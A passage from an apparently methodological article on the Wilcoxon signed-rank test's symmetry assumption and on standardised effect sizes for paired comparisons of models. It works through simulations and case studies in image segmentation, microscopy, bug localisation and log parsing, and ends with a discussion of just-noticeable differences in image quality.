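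Checking for symmetry beforehand is difficult. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, says that strict use of the Wilcoxon test should start with a test of symmetry, but that failing to reject symmetry doesn't prove it. On a large test set, a symmetry test will also detect very slight asymmetry. Such asymmetry can still make a Wilcoxon test of the mean misleading, because the Wilcoxon $z$ grows with $n$ too, whereas a slight departure from normality is harmless to the t-test at that size.

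*The robusTest package* (2022) concludes that the standard test is unsuitable for testing either the median or symmetry. When the differences are asymmetric, the test has the wrong false positive rate for the hypothesis that their median is zero. It can also miss asymmetry if the sum of two randomly chosen differences is equally likely to be positive or negative. The R package includes a version with the correct false positive rate in large samples for the hypothesis that positive and negative sums are equally likely, but this version still doesn't test the mean.

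### False positives when the means are equal

Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, traces the test's reputation for safety to statistics textbooks. Of the 25 he reviewed, 18 say that non-parametric methods, which include the Wilcoxon test, make no assumptions of one kind or another, and seven say they make few or fewer assumptions. Only about half mention that the Wilcoxon test assumes symmetry. Many say the t-test requires normal scores or normal differences, although it requires neither on a large test set. According to Urbano, Wilcoxon wanted to simplify calculation in the days before computers, not to make a test robust to non-normal data.

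Urbano then simulated paired differences whose true mean was zero. For each distribution and sample size he drew 100,000 samples, ran both tests at the 0.05 level and counted the rejections. When the distribution had heavy tails, several peaks or only a few possible values, both tests stayed close to 5% for samples of 50 or more. The results for an asymmetric distribution were very different:

| Sample size | False positives, t-test | False positives, Wilcoxon test |
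|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.4% | 0% |
| 50 | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| 500 | 5.2% | 62.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.0% | 100% |

The error rate in the top row is zero because the Wilcoxon test's smallest possible p-value there is 0.0625, so the test can never reject at the 5% level. As the sample grows, the t-test's error rate gets close to 5% because of the central limit theorem, while the Wilcoxon test's error rate rises because the test detects the asymmetry.

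Urbano measured the skewness of the differences for 53,703 pairs of search systems, each over 50 queries, to find out how asymmetric real comparisons are. He then repeated the simulation at skewness levels typical of those pairs. The table gives the Wilcoxon test's false positive rates.

| Skewness | Share of search comparisons with less skewness | 50 cases | 500 cases | 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
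| 0.25 | about 25% | 5.2% | 7.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.5 | about 50% | 6.1% | 15.6% | 84.1% |
| 1 | about 75% | 9.2% | 45.2% | 100% |
| 1.5 | about 90% | 14.1% | 75.7% | 100% |
| 3 | about 99% | 31.6% | 99.2% | 100% |

At the median skewness, the Wilcoxon test is nearly accurate on 50 cases but wrong most of the time on 5,000. Skewness also affects the t-test, whose false positive rate at a skewness of 3 was 7.5% on 50 cases but only 5.4% on 500.

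These percentages don't transfer directly to image models, because they come from search data and the skewness of 50 differences is a noisy measure. The mechanism still applies, since segmentation differences are likely to be asymmetric whenever one network occasionally misses a tumour that the other finds. Two trained networks rarely have exactly equal means, so a false positive in Urbano's strict sense will also be rare. The more common danger is that the means differ slightly but the p-value mostly reflects asymmetry, in which case the test may even favour the network with the worse mean.

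In *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019) based their simulations on actual evaluation scores. They fitted a statistical model to the scores of two search systems, including how the scores vary together from query to query. They then gave both systems the same distribution of scores, which made the true means equal, and generated results for new queries. The simulations produced more than 500 million p-values, half of them for systems with equal means. In that half, the t-test kept its false positive rate at the chosen level. The Wilcoxon test generally exceeded that level, and the excess grew as the number of queries increased from 25 to 100.

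Two systems with the same distribution of scores can have asymmetric differences. Suppose there are three equally common types of query, on which A scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and B scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. Both systems produce the same three scores equally often. But B scores 0.1 higher on two types and 0.2 lower on the third, so the differences have a mean of zero without being symmetric. Symmetry requires the systems to be interchangeable on each query, which is a stronger condition than having the same distribution of scores.

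In *Inference at Scale*, Ihemelandu and Ekstrand (2023) applied the same kind of simulation to much larger test sets. They used results from a passage-search benchmark with 6,980 queries and from film and video recommendation for up to 32,509 users, and simulated samples of 25 to 20,000 requests. The Wilcoxon test's false positive rate was close to the expected rate on small samples and rose above it on large ones, while the t-test's rate stayed close throughout. They explain that slight deviations from symmetry usually go undetected in small samples but become significant in large ones.

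They advise against using the Wilcoxon test on such data, but they don't suggest that the t-test stops trivial differences from being statistically significant. On their largest samples, every test readily detected extremely small effects, so they recommend reporting the effect size as well as the p-value.

### The case for the test

Parapar, Losada and colleagues (2019) recommended the opposite in *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*. They modelled the scores that real search systems gave to relevant and irrelevant documents, and drew artificial search results from those models. To make the null hypothesis true, they drew two sets of results from the same model for each query. The Wilcoxon test's false positive rate was close to 5%, while the t-test's was somewhat lower. When they raised the scores of relevant documents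 in one of the models, the Wilcoxon test detected the improvement more often than the t-test did.

Urbano suggests that the disagreement comes from how the simulation constructs the null hypothesis. Two independent draws from one model are interchangeable, so their differences are distributed symmetrically, as the Wilcoxon test assumes. The simulation therefore shows that the test works when both sets of scores come from the same system. It doesn't cover different systems with equal means, which is the relevant case when a paper compares average scores.

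The Wilcoxon test does have more power than the t-test on some data. Urbano and colleagues were surprised to find it slightly more powerful for some search metrics, though less powerful for others. They cite William Conover, who notes that the Wilcoxon test can be more efficient when differences have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution. If the differences follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, the t-test needs about 50% more cases to match the Wilcoxon test's power in a large sample. If the differences are normally distributed, the Wilcoxon test needs about 5% more cases than the t-test.

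The extra power matters most when there are few test cases. Parapar and colleagues worked with at most 50 queries, and Ihemelandu and Ekstrand found that the tests had indistinguishable power on large samples. A researcher with 10,000 images seldom needs the extra power but still faces the risk from asymmetry.

*Time for a change* lists resistance to outliers as an advantage of the test, and this is a better reason to use it on image data. Some metrics produce extreme values that mean little. PSNR, for example, has no upper limit, so a nearly perfect reconstruction of a blank image can outweigh dozens of ordinary images in the mean. Users need to know about other extreme values, such as a Dice score of zero for a tumour that a network missed. Using ranks reduces the weight of both kinds of extreme value.

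The test can also be a good choice because it doesn't test the mean. In the example with 900 gains and 100 losses, A is better on nine images out of ten. A radiographer who corrects every outline by hand, and redraws any bad one from scratch, might lose as much time over a bad outline as over a terrible one. A's performance on a typical image could then matter more to the radiographer than its average Dice.

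The signed-rank test tests only indirectly whether A is better on a typical image. Its result depends on sums of pairs of score differences, so large losses still count for more than small ones. The share of images on which A is better, or the median difference, describes the typical image directly. The sign test, which counts only wins and losses, can test whether A wins more often than it loses. If a paper bases its claim on mean scores, the paired t-test and the confidence interval for the mean difference fit that claim better.

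### A mean gain that the ranks miss

Le and Huynh (2026), in *MGT–UNet*, compared a new network for outlining breast lesions on ultrasound scans with the strongest competing network, UNet++. They trained each network several times with different random seeds and averaged its Dice scores for each image across runs, which gave one paired difference for each of the 91 test images with a lesion. The new network's mean Dice was 3.46 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 6.51), but the Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.690.

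The interval excludes zero because it is a $t$ interval for the mean. Its width implies a $t$ of about 2.25, so a paired t-test would have given a p-value of about 0.03. The p-value of 0.690 corresponds to a $z$ of only 0.4. Le and Huynh explain the result by counting images. The new network was better on 44, worse on 44 and equal on 3. Most differences were close to zero, and a few large improvements on difficult images produced most of the mean gain.

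Le and Huynh had decided in advance to use the t-test if the differences passed a Shapiro-Wilk test of normality and the Wilcoxon test if they failed. The differences failed, so the rule changed the question from whether the mean Dice was higher to whether the sum of two differences was more often positive than negative. The rule also determined whether the result was significant, though researchers often treat such rules as technical safeguards.

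Le and Huynh conclude that the improvement was not statistically significant and that the network needs testing on more patients. More patients would help, but the t-test and the signed-rank test might still disagree. With ten times as many images and the same pattern of differences, $t$ would be about 7.1 and the signed-rank $z$ about 1.3.

The new network appears no better than UNet++ on a typical lesion but much better on a few. With 91 skewed differences, a t-test p-value of 0.03 is only moderate evidence that the mean gain is real. If the gain is real, its value depends on those few images. A lesion that UNet++ missed and the new network found could matter more to a patient than small gains on the other 90 scans.

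### Means far above medians

Pregowska (2026), in *Implicit neural representations for larval zebrafish brain microscopy*, compared four ways of representing a microscope image as a neural network that takes a position and returns a brightness. For each of 950 images she hid 40% of the pixel columns, trained the network on a sample of the remaining pixels, and measured PSNR on the hidden part. Two of the four methods, Haar and SIREN, show how much the choice of summary matters:

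| Images | Haar, mean PSNR | SIREN, mean PSNR | Haar, median PSNR | SIREN, median PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 950 | 26.09 dB | 13.90 dB | 14.10 dB | 13.00 dB |
| 227 selected atlas slices | 69.68 dB | 17.72 dB | 64.10 dB | 17.74 dB |
| 723 mixed images | 12.41 dB | 12.70 dB | 12.96 dB | 12.54 dB |

Over all 950 images, Haar's mean is 12 dB higher than SIREN's, but its median is only about 1 dB higher. All of its lead in the mean comes from the 227 atlas slices. Many of these became almost uniform when Pregowska rescaled their brightness, and a network can reproduce a uniform image almost perfectly. Haar scored 100 dB or more on 67 of the slices, while SIREN did so on none.

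The Wilcoxon test on all 950 images gave p = 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴. Ranking the differences reduces the influence of extreme values, since a lead of 80 dB counts for little more than one of 30 dB, but doesn't remove it. Haar's lead on the atlas slices is so large that these slices get nearly all of the highest ranks. They make up 24% of the images but account for about 42% of the total rank sum.

On the 723 mixed images, Haar has the higher median but SIREN has the higher mean. Pregowska reports that Haar outperforms SIREN on these images, with a Wilcoxon p-value below 10⁻⁵, but her other figures suggest that the test favoured SIREN. If the mixed images had favoured neither model, the atlas slices alone would have given a rank-biserial correlation of about 0.42 over all 950 images. The p-value for all 950 implies a correlation of only about 0.29, so the mixed images must have lowered it by favouring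 SIREN.

This would make sense if Haar's losses on the mixed images were typically larger than its gains. Its scores vary much more than SIREN's, and their lower quartile is 10.2 dB, compared with 12.1 dB for SIREN. A paired t-test would also favour SIREN, because the two methods' standard deviations imply a $t$ between about 2.3 and 4.6, whatever the correlation between their scores.

A two-sided p-value doesn't show which model is ahead, and comparing medians doesn't reliably show the direction of a signed-rank test. Reporting $W^+$ and $W^-$ alongside the p-value would have shown it. But no single test on all 950 images would show that Haar is far ahead on the atlas slices and slightly behind, on average, on everything else.

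## Effect sizes for paired comparisons and their limits

Zhu and colleagues, like Ihemelandu and Ekstrand, respond to tiny p-values on large test sets by recommending that researchers also report an effect size, which describes how large a difference is. This is good advice if the effect size is the mean difference in Dice or decibels. Many papers instead report a standardised effect size, which divides the difference by a measure of spread or replaces the difference with ranks. Standardised effect sizes don't grow with the number of images, but they are poor guides to practical importance because even a trivial difference can have a large one.

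### The measures

The table lists nine effect sizes for a paired comparison. The last column gives their values for the earlier example of two segmentation networks, now with mean Dice scores of 0.901 for A and 0.900 for B on 10,000 images. The standard deviation is 0.10 for each network's scores and 0.02 for the paired differences. Values that depend on the shape of the distribution assume it is normal. The symbol $r_{rb}$ denotes the rank-biserial correlation, because $r$ usually stands for a different measure, the signed-rank $z$ (written $Z$ in its formula) divided by $\sqrt{N}$.

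| Measure | Formula | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference with 95% interval | $\bar d \pm 1.96\,s/\sqrt{N}$ | A's average lead, in the metric's own units | 0.001 (0.0006 to 0.0014) |
| Relative error reduction | $\bar d\,/\,(1 - \text{B's mean score})$ | Share of B's error that A removes | 1% |
| $d_z$ | $\bar d / s$ | A's average lead relative to how much the lead varies between images | 0.05 |
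| $d_{av}$ | $\bar d\,/\,\tfrac{1}{2}(s_A + s_B)$ | A's average lead relative to how much the scores vary between images | 0.01 |
| $r$ | $Z/\sqrt{N}$ | The signed-rank $z$ with the effect of sample size removed | 0.049 |
| $r_{rb}$ | $(W^+ - W^-)/(W^+ + W^-)$ | How far the ranked differences favour A | 0.056 |
| Share of images improved | $N_+/N$ | How often A beats B on the same image | 52% |
| Cliff's delta | $P(a > b) - P(a < b)$ | How much more often a random score of A's beats a random score of B's than the reverse | 0.006 |
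| Cohen's $g$ | $n_{10}/(n_{10} + n_{01}) - 0.5$ | How unevenly the models split the cases that only one of them gets right | Only for 0/1 scores |

Relative error reduction is easy to explain but depends heavily on the starting score. Raising Dice from 0.900 to 0.901 removes 1% of the error, and raising it from 0.998 to 0.999 removes half. The formula in the table also assumes a metric with a maximum of 1, so it doesn't work for PSNR, which has no maximum.

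$d_z$ and $d_{av}$ have the same numerator, and both go by the name "Cohen's d" in published papers. When the two models' scores have equal standard deviations and a correlation of $\rho$,

$$d_z = \frac{d_{av}}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}.$$

The two effect sizes, $d_z$ and $d_{av}$, are equal at a correlation of 0.5. At 0.98, as in the example, $d_z$ is five times $d_{av}$, and at 0.995 it is ten times. A paper that reports "Cohen's d" without a formula can therefore leave readers uncertain about the effect size by a factor of five or ten.

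The two rank measures are also easy to confuse. If no differences are zero, $r$ is about 0.87 times $r_{rb}$, so it can't reach 1 even when A wins on every image. Some researchers count each image twice in $N$, once for each model, which divides $r$ by a further 1.4.

Cliff's delta ignores the pairing. It compares A's score on one image with B's scores on all the others, so variation in image difficulty hides a small difference between the models. In the example, it is about a tenth of the rank-biserial correlation. It suits comparisons of two models tested on separate sets of images.

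Cohen's $g$ is an effect size for McNemar's test. In Williams's comparison on Danish and English sentences, the graph network was right on 198 of the 357 pairs that only one model got right, so $g$ is 198/357 − 0.5, or 0.055. $g$ can be large even when the accuracies barely differ. If two classifiers disagree on only 12 of 10,000 images, and A is right on 10 and B on the other 2, $g$ is 0.33, although A's accuracy is only 0.08 percentage points higher.

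### Cohen's cut-offs

Researchers usually interpret these numbers with cut-offs from Jacob Cohen's *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences*, whose second edition appeared in 1988.

| Measure | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| $r$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| $g$ | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Cliff's delta (not Cohen's) | 0.147 | 0.33 | 0.474 |

Cohen proposed cut-offs for small, medium and large effects to help psychologists decide how many people to study. That calculation needs a guess at the effect size, and many researchers had no basis for one. He thought of a medium effect as one that a careful observer could see with the naked eye. In his example, the difference in height is small between 15- and 16-year-old girls, medium between 14- and 18-year-olds, and large between 13- and 18-year-olds. He recommended the cut-offs only where nothing better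 was available.

The cut-offs for Cliff's delta are converted from those for $d$. Each is the proportion of two normal curves' combined area that doesn't overlap when $d$ is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The rank-biserial correlation has no cut-offs of its own, so researchers use those for $r$ or Cliff's delta.

None of these numbers came from a study of what users of a segmentation network would notice. Cohen also defined $d$ for two separate groups, with the spread of the scores in the denominator, so his cut-offs fit $d_{av}$ better than $d_z$. Rao and Chimalakonda (2026), who compare ways of training models to find the source files responsible for software bugs, warn that $d_z$ is routinely larger than a $d$ for independent samples computed on the same data, because correlated scores shrink the denominator of $d_z$. They therefore report the usual cut-offs as a convention, not a strict benchmark.

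### Consistency is not importance

Suppose model A's Dice score is higher than B's by exactly 0.0001 on every image. For outlines of 1,000 voxels, that is a tenth of a voxel. Every difference is positive, so the rank-biserial correlation is 1, its maximum, and the share of images improved is 100%. $d_z$ is undefined because the standard deviation of the differences is zero. If the differences varied slightly around the same mean, with a standard deviation of 0.00001, $d_z$ would be 10, more than twelve times Cohen's cut-off for a large effect. It would grow without limit as the standard deviation approached zero.

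Now suppose that A and B produce identical outlines on 99% of scans, but on the remaining 1% A finds a tumour that B misses, which raises Dice by 0.8. The mean difference is 0.008, or 80 times as large as before. But $d_z$ is 0.10, which is below Cohen's cut-off for a small effect, because the few large gains increase the standard deviation as well as the mean. If the researcher drops the zero differences, the rank-biserial correlation is again 1, so it is the same for a model that finds missed tumours as for one that adds a tenth of a voxel to every outline.

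The effect sizes $d_z$ and $r_{rb}$ measure how consistently one model leads the other. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a $d_z$ of 0.5 means that model A is better on 69% of images. $d_z$ is also the right number for choosing the size of a test set, since about $(2.8/d_z)^2$ images give an 80% chance of a significant paired t-test at the 0.05 level. To judge whether the difference matters, however, a researcher needs its size in units that have some consequence for the user.

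A standardised effect size is also only an estimate. When the true $d_z$ is small, its standard error is about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so with 100 images a true value of 0.05 can easily appear as −0.1 or 0.2. With 10,000 images the standard error is 0.01.

### A loss of 0.0075 in Dice

*Detection-Guided ROI-Constrained Diffusion for Weakly Supervised White Blood Cell Segmentation* (Bamwenda, Özerdem and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds and outlines white blood cells in microscope images. One program locates the cell, and a network then outlines it within a cropped region. During training, the network also learns to remove artificial noise from images, a technique called diffusion. To test whether diffusion helped, the researchers used 2,063 test images to compare the full network with a version trained only to outline cells.

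The full network did slightly worse than the version without diffusion, with a mean Dice of 0.7188 compared with 0.7263, a difference of −0.0075 (95% confidence interval −0.0083 to −0.0066). The Wilcoxon test gave $W$ = 533,839 and p = 3.61 × 10⁻⁸¹. Bamwenda and colleagues describe the difference as statistically significant but small, at less than one percentage point of Dice. For outlines of 1,000 pixels, this is seven or eight pixels of overlap.

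They report no standardised effect size for this comparison, but their figures are enough to reconstruct three:

1. The interval is 0.0017 wide, which implies a standard error of about 0.00043. Multiplying by $\sqrt{2063}$, or 45.4, gives a standard deviation of about 0.020 for the paired differences, so $d_z$ is about 0.38 in absolute value.
2. The p-value corresponds to a $z$ of about 19.1. Dividing by 45.4 gives an $r$ of about 0.42.
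3. The ranks from 1 to 2,063 add up to 2,129,016. If $W$ is the smaller rank sum, as in SciPy's output, the larger one is 1,595,177, and $r_{rb}$ is about 0.50.

The third value is slightly too high to match the p-value. The two match if about 22 of the images had a difference of zero and were excluded from the test, which lowers $r_{rb}$ to about 0.49.

| Reconstructed effect size | Absolute value | Label |
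|---|---|---|
| $d_z$ | 0.38 | Small |
| $r$ | 0.42 | Medium |
| $r_{rb}$, with the cut-offs for $r$ | 0.49 | Medium |
| $r_{rb}$, with the cut-offs for Cliff's delta | 0.49 | Large |

A researcher could therefore describe the same loss of 0.0075 as small, medium or large without making an arithmetic error. Counting each image twice would reduce $r$ to just under 0.30, which is small. $d_{av}$ would probably be far lower than any of these values. For example, it would be 0.05 if the Dice scores of each version had a standard deviation of 0.15.

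The standardised sizes are this high because the loss was fairly consistent, as one would expect from two versions of one network. Other results in the same study give a better sense of how large the loss was. When Bamwenda and colleagues included the images on which the first program failed to locate the cell properly, mean Dice fell by 0.0483, more than six times the loss from diffusion. On images from another collection, the program produced a usable region for only 18% of cells, and mean Dice on those was 0.376. Someone who wanted to improve the system would do better to work on locating cells than on the diffusion component, despite its large rank-biserial correlation.

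Even a small loss can be enough to settle a decision. Diffusion was supposed to improve the outlines, but the interval excludes any average improvement on images like these. If a developer can leave the component out, the Dice results give no reason to keep it.

Le and Huynh's comparison of networks for outlining breast lesions makes a useful contrast, because most of the gain in mean Dice came from a few difficult scans. Reconstructing the same measures from their interval and p-value gives:

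| Comparison | Difference in mean Dice | $d_z$ | $r_{rb}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cells, with and without diffusion | −0.0075 | −0.38 | −0.49 |
| Breast lesions, new network and UNet++ | 0.0346 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The gain on breast lesions is more than four times as large as the loss on blood cells, but both of its standardised effect sizes are smaller. The gain is much less certain, but a confidence interval shows this better than $d_z$, because a lower $d_z$ could also mean that the difference was smaller.

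### An effect size of 0.82 with a p-value of 0.18

Standardised effect sizes are also easy to miscalculate, and errors are hard to spot because the values have no units. *Pseudo-RGB Slice Stacking in 2D ResUNet for High-Sensitivity Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Segmentation* (Desai, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of a network that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. In one comparison of 1,659 slices, the flat images that make up a scan, the two versions had identical Dice scores on 937. For the other 722, the Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.1828, but the paper reports a rank-biserial correlation of 0.821.

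Desai and colleagues sensibly claim no benefit from this result, but zero differences can't explain the large coefficient and non-significant p-value if both calculations use the same 722 slices. They attribute the combination to those zeros and call it a recognised sign of a sample with many ties. With 722 differences, however, a rank-biserial correlation of 0.821 corresponds to a $z$ of about 19 and a p-value of around 10⁻⁸¹, so at least one of the two reported numbers must be wrong.

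The paper gives no formula for the coefficient, but it is possible to work out what probably happened. A p-value of 0.1828 corresponds to a $z$ of 1.33, which for 722 differences implies a smaller rank sum $W$ of about 123,000. If $T$ is the total of all the ranks, the absolute value of the rank-biserial correlation is

$$|r_{rb}| = 1 - \frac{2W}{T}.$$

The ranks from 1 to 722 add up to 261,003, and those from 1 to 1,659 add up to 1,376,970. The two totals give very different results:

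| Total in the denominator | $T$ | Absolute value of $r_{rb}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the 722 non-zero differences | 261,003 | 0.06 |
| Ranks for all 1,659 slices | 1,376,970 | 0.821 |

The second row matches the published value to three decimal places, so the software probably dropped the zeros before computing $W$, while the code for the effect size still used the original number of slices. With that mistake, even two versions whose gains and losses balanced perfectly would get a coefficient of 0.81. The correct value, about 0.06, is consistent with the p-value and below the cut-off for a small effect.

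A few simple figures would have prevented the confusion. The network's output changed the Dice score on only 44% of slices, and a reader would also want to know how many of those got better, how many got worse, and by how much on average. It would help to know what differed between the versions as well. The paper presents the comparison as a test of averaging the network's predictions over flipped copies of each slice, but also says that both versions used this averaging. (The slices came from only 12 patients, and a test on the patients' averages gave p = 0.52.)

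In another comparison from the same paper, a version that received three copies of one slice had a mean Dice of 0.7314, compared with 0.7133 for a version that received three neighbouring slices. According to its caption, the results table includes a rank-biserial correlation for this comparison too, but the cell is empty. The omission matters little, since the means already show a gain of 1.8 percentage points.

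### Which spread goes in the denominator

A standardised effect size depends on what counts as one observation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested language models on puzzles that involve rearranging a list by swapping neighbouring items. On the harder puzzles, o3-mini solved 42.1% by reasoning alone and 94.2% when it could call a program that searches for the solution. The researchers ran each condition three times and calculated Cohen's d with each run's accuracy as one observation. They report values above 30 for every model, although the rounded figures for o3-mini give about 29.

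The program allowed o3-mini to solve 52 more puzzles in every 100, which is a very large difference. But $d$ is as high as 29 mostly because its denominator is tiny. The models ran at a setting meant to remove randomness from their answers, so the three accuracies varied by only one or two percentage points, mainly because of small irregularities in the computing hardware and software. Guo and colleagues caution that the number isn't a conventional effect size. If each puzzle counts as one observation instead, with a score of 0 or 1, the same formula gives a $d$ of about 1.3.

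The choice between computing $d$ across runs and across puzzles matters more when the difference is small. When the prompt encouraged longer reasoning, o3-mini's accuracy rose from 42.1% to 43.1%. This gives a $d$ of about 0.46 across runs, which is almost a medium effect, but only 0.02 across puzzles.

A $d$ computed across runs can grow with the size of the test set, although standardised effect sizes are supposed to avoid this. Each run's accuracy is an average over puzzles, and averages over more puzzles usually vary less from run to run. If the random errors on different puzzles were independent, a test set four times as large would halve the standard deviation between runs and double $d$.

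Rao and Chimalakonda's results show that the choice of denominator can change the conclusion drawn from the same observations. They trained three models to rank a project's source files by how likely each is to contain a reported bug. For 63 pairs of projects, they measured how much a model gained from extra training data from the other project. Two of their metrics are mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 divided by the position of the highest-ranked faulty file, and mean average precision (MAP), which considers all the faulty files. A third, Top-10, is the share of bug reports with a faulty file among the first ten results.

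| Model and metric | Mean gain | $d_z$ | Pairs with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLAZE, MRR | 0.029 | 0.49 | 60.3% |
| BLAZE, MAP | 0.025 | 0.53 | 66.7% |
| BLAZE, Top-10 | 0.045 | 0.60 | 66.7% |
| TRANP-CNN, MAP | 0.045 | 0.96 | 77.8% |

The last two rows have the same mean gain, but one effect is medium and the other large because the second gain varied less. The two gains may not be equally valuable, since the metrics differ, but $d_z$ doesn't measure value.

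Rao and Chimalakonda warn about the cut-offs but still use one to decide whether the extra data brings a practical benefit. They require a significant result and a $d_z$ of at least 0.5 on MRR and MAP, and acknowledge that they chose this rule after seeing the data. BLAZE passes on MAP but narrowly fails on MRR, even though its gain on MRR was slightly larger. The 95% interval for its $d_z$ on MRR runs from 0.29 to 0.69, so the true value could be above or below 0.5.

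Their description of gains and losses is more useful to someone deciding whether to use the extra data. On MRR, BLAZE improved for 38 pairs of projects, with a median gain of 0.040, and got worse for 25, with a median loss of 0.017 and a largest loss of 0.045. For a third model, COOBA, the largest loss was 0.240. A developer who will use the model on one project needs to know about that risk and can't infer it from a $d_z$ of 0.27.

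Relative gains can be just as confusing. TRANP-CNN's MRR rose from 0.165 to 0.214, which Rao and Chimalakonda describe as a relative gain of 29.8%. The same change closes only 5.9% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Both percentages are correct, and a reader needs the two raw scores to interpret either.

### Significant differences with an effect size below 0.1

So far the danger has been that a standardised effect size makes a trivial difference look important. Sorrenti and Miranskyy (2026), in *On Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Automated Log Parsing*, seem at first to show such an effect size working as intended. They trained models to label the parts of web server records, such as the date and the visitor's address. Their error score is the number of single-character corrections the output needs, divided by the length of the correct output. They tested one type of model, the Transformer,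 with limits of 256, 756 and 4,188 units of text on how much of a long record it could read.

Every difference between the three limits was statistically significant, but the absolute value of $r$ was always below 0.1. Sorrenti and Miranskyy conclude that the limit has a negligible effect in practice. Their percentages of outliers imply about 935,000 error scores for each limit. With that many scores, an $r$ of 0.002 would be significant at the 0.05 level if the scores were independent. The p-values were therefore almost certain to be small, and $r$ correctly removes the effect of the sample size.

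The error scores themselves complicate the conclusion:

| Limit | Mean error | Lower quartile | Median error | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 756 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 4,188 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The mean error is about 0.04 higher with the highest limit than with the lowest, or about four more corrections per 100 characters, but the median doesn't change. The easiest records improve a little while the harder ones get worse, so the signed ranks largely cancel out and $r$ stays close to zero.

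A mean difference of 0.04 isn't obviously negligible. Sorrenti and Miranskyy judge a difference of about that size negligible by its $r$, but in the same paper's main result they present a smaller difference, 0.034, as a substantial improvement. There, the Transformer had a mean error of 0.111 and the next best model, Mamba, had 0.145, and they describe the difference as a 23.4% reduction in error.

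Their practical advice still holds despite this objection. The highest limit did not improve the mean or median error and made the Transformer about six times slower to run, so there was little reason to choose it. This reasoning depends on the mean errors and running times, not on the label "negligible". If the highest limit had instead reduced the mean error by 0.04 through better results on the worst records, $r$ could have been just as small, and a user might have preferred the slower model.

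### Comparing across metrics

The best argument for standardised effect sizes is that raw differences in different metrics aren't comparable. For example, a gain of 1 dB in PSNR can't be compared directly with a gain of 0.01 in SSIM. Dividing each gain by a standard deviation puts both on the same unitless scale.

In *The Mighty ToRR*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested 14 language models on ten sets of questions about tables. Some sets use accuracy, while others use ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference text's wording appears in the model's answer. The researchers calculated a paired Cohen's d and concluded that the practical differences between most pairs of models were small.

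The common cut-offs for small and medium values of $d_z$ don't measure practical importance. Suppose that in every 100 questions, A alone answers 20 correctly and B alone answers 10 correctly. A gives ten more correct answers per 100, but $d_z$ is only 0.19, below the cut-off for a small effect, because the differences between right-or-wrong scores vary so much. Now suppose that on a test set scored with ROUGE, A leads by an average of 0.01 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.02. Then $d_z$ is 0.5, a medium effect, though few readers would notice such a small change in wording.

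Averaging several scores for each question can also change $d_z$. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues presented each question with its table in 35 different formats. Averaging a model's scores over the formats removes some of the random variation, which usually raises $d_z$ without changing the mean difference. Two models could then appear further apart only because the researchers tested each question more often.

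In Reissmann and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's colourisation results, captions raised the U-Net's SSIM by 0.010 and Stable Diffusion's PSNR by 1.132 dB, and $d_z$ was 0.40 for both. The two gains were therefore about equally consistent from image to image, and a researcher would need about the same number of images to detect either. However, viewers might not value the two gains equally.

Standardised sizes allow some fair comparisons across metrics. If the same two models have a $d_z$ of 0.40 on one metric and 0.20 on another, detecting the difference on the second metric takes four times as many images. Standardising also makes sense when a scale has no natural unit, such as the total score on a psychological questionnaire, which is the kind of data Cohen had in mind. But a Dice difference translates into pixels of overlap, and an accuracy difference into additional correct answers, so dividing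 by a standard deviation discards information that a user could interpret.

A researcher can compare the importance of differences across metrics by dividing each raw difference by the margin, the smallest difference that would matter on that metric. With margins of 0.5 dB in PSNR and 0.02 in SSIM, Stable Diffusion's gain would be 2.3 times the margin and the U-Net's would be half the margin, although their $d_z$ is the same.

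## Deciding how large a difference matters

The margins of 0.5 dB and 0.02 in the last example were only for illustration. A real margin needs a reason why smaller differences don't matter. Researchers have based margins on what people can see, how far experts disagree, how a later step is affected, which output people prefer, and what the better model costs. These approaches can give very different margins for the same metric.

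### What people can see

For images that people will look at, the margin could be the smallest difference they can notice. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues, 2025) defines the just-noticeable difference (JND) as the smallest distortion that a random observer detects half the time. Researchers can measure it by asking people to pick the more distorted of two images. People who see no difference have to guess and are right half the time, so one JND corresponds to 75% correct answers.

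*Joint Dictionary Learning for Example-based Image Super-resolution* (2017) reports a difference below this limit. Its method for enlarging small images had an average PSNR of 30.02 dB, compared with 29.93 dB for an earlier method, and the paper concedes that a gain of about 0.1 dB on one image is not visible.

The JND depends on display size, viewing distance, lighting and the type of test. Mohammadi and colleagues note that it has no universally accepted full definition. Some tests enlarge the images, double the differences between them and make them flicker, so people notice distortions they would otherwise miss. A margin from such a test might suit an archive whose users zoom in on old photographs, but it would be too strict for snapshots on a phone.

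The JND also has no fixed equivalent in decibels. *JLD* (2026), which proposes a new measure of how different two images look, compares two copies of an image, one brightened and one blurred, that have the same PSNR. People rated the brightened copy 4.4 on average and the blurred one 1.2, where higher is better. A margin of 0.5 dB could therefore include some differences that nobody would see and others that are obvious.

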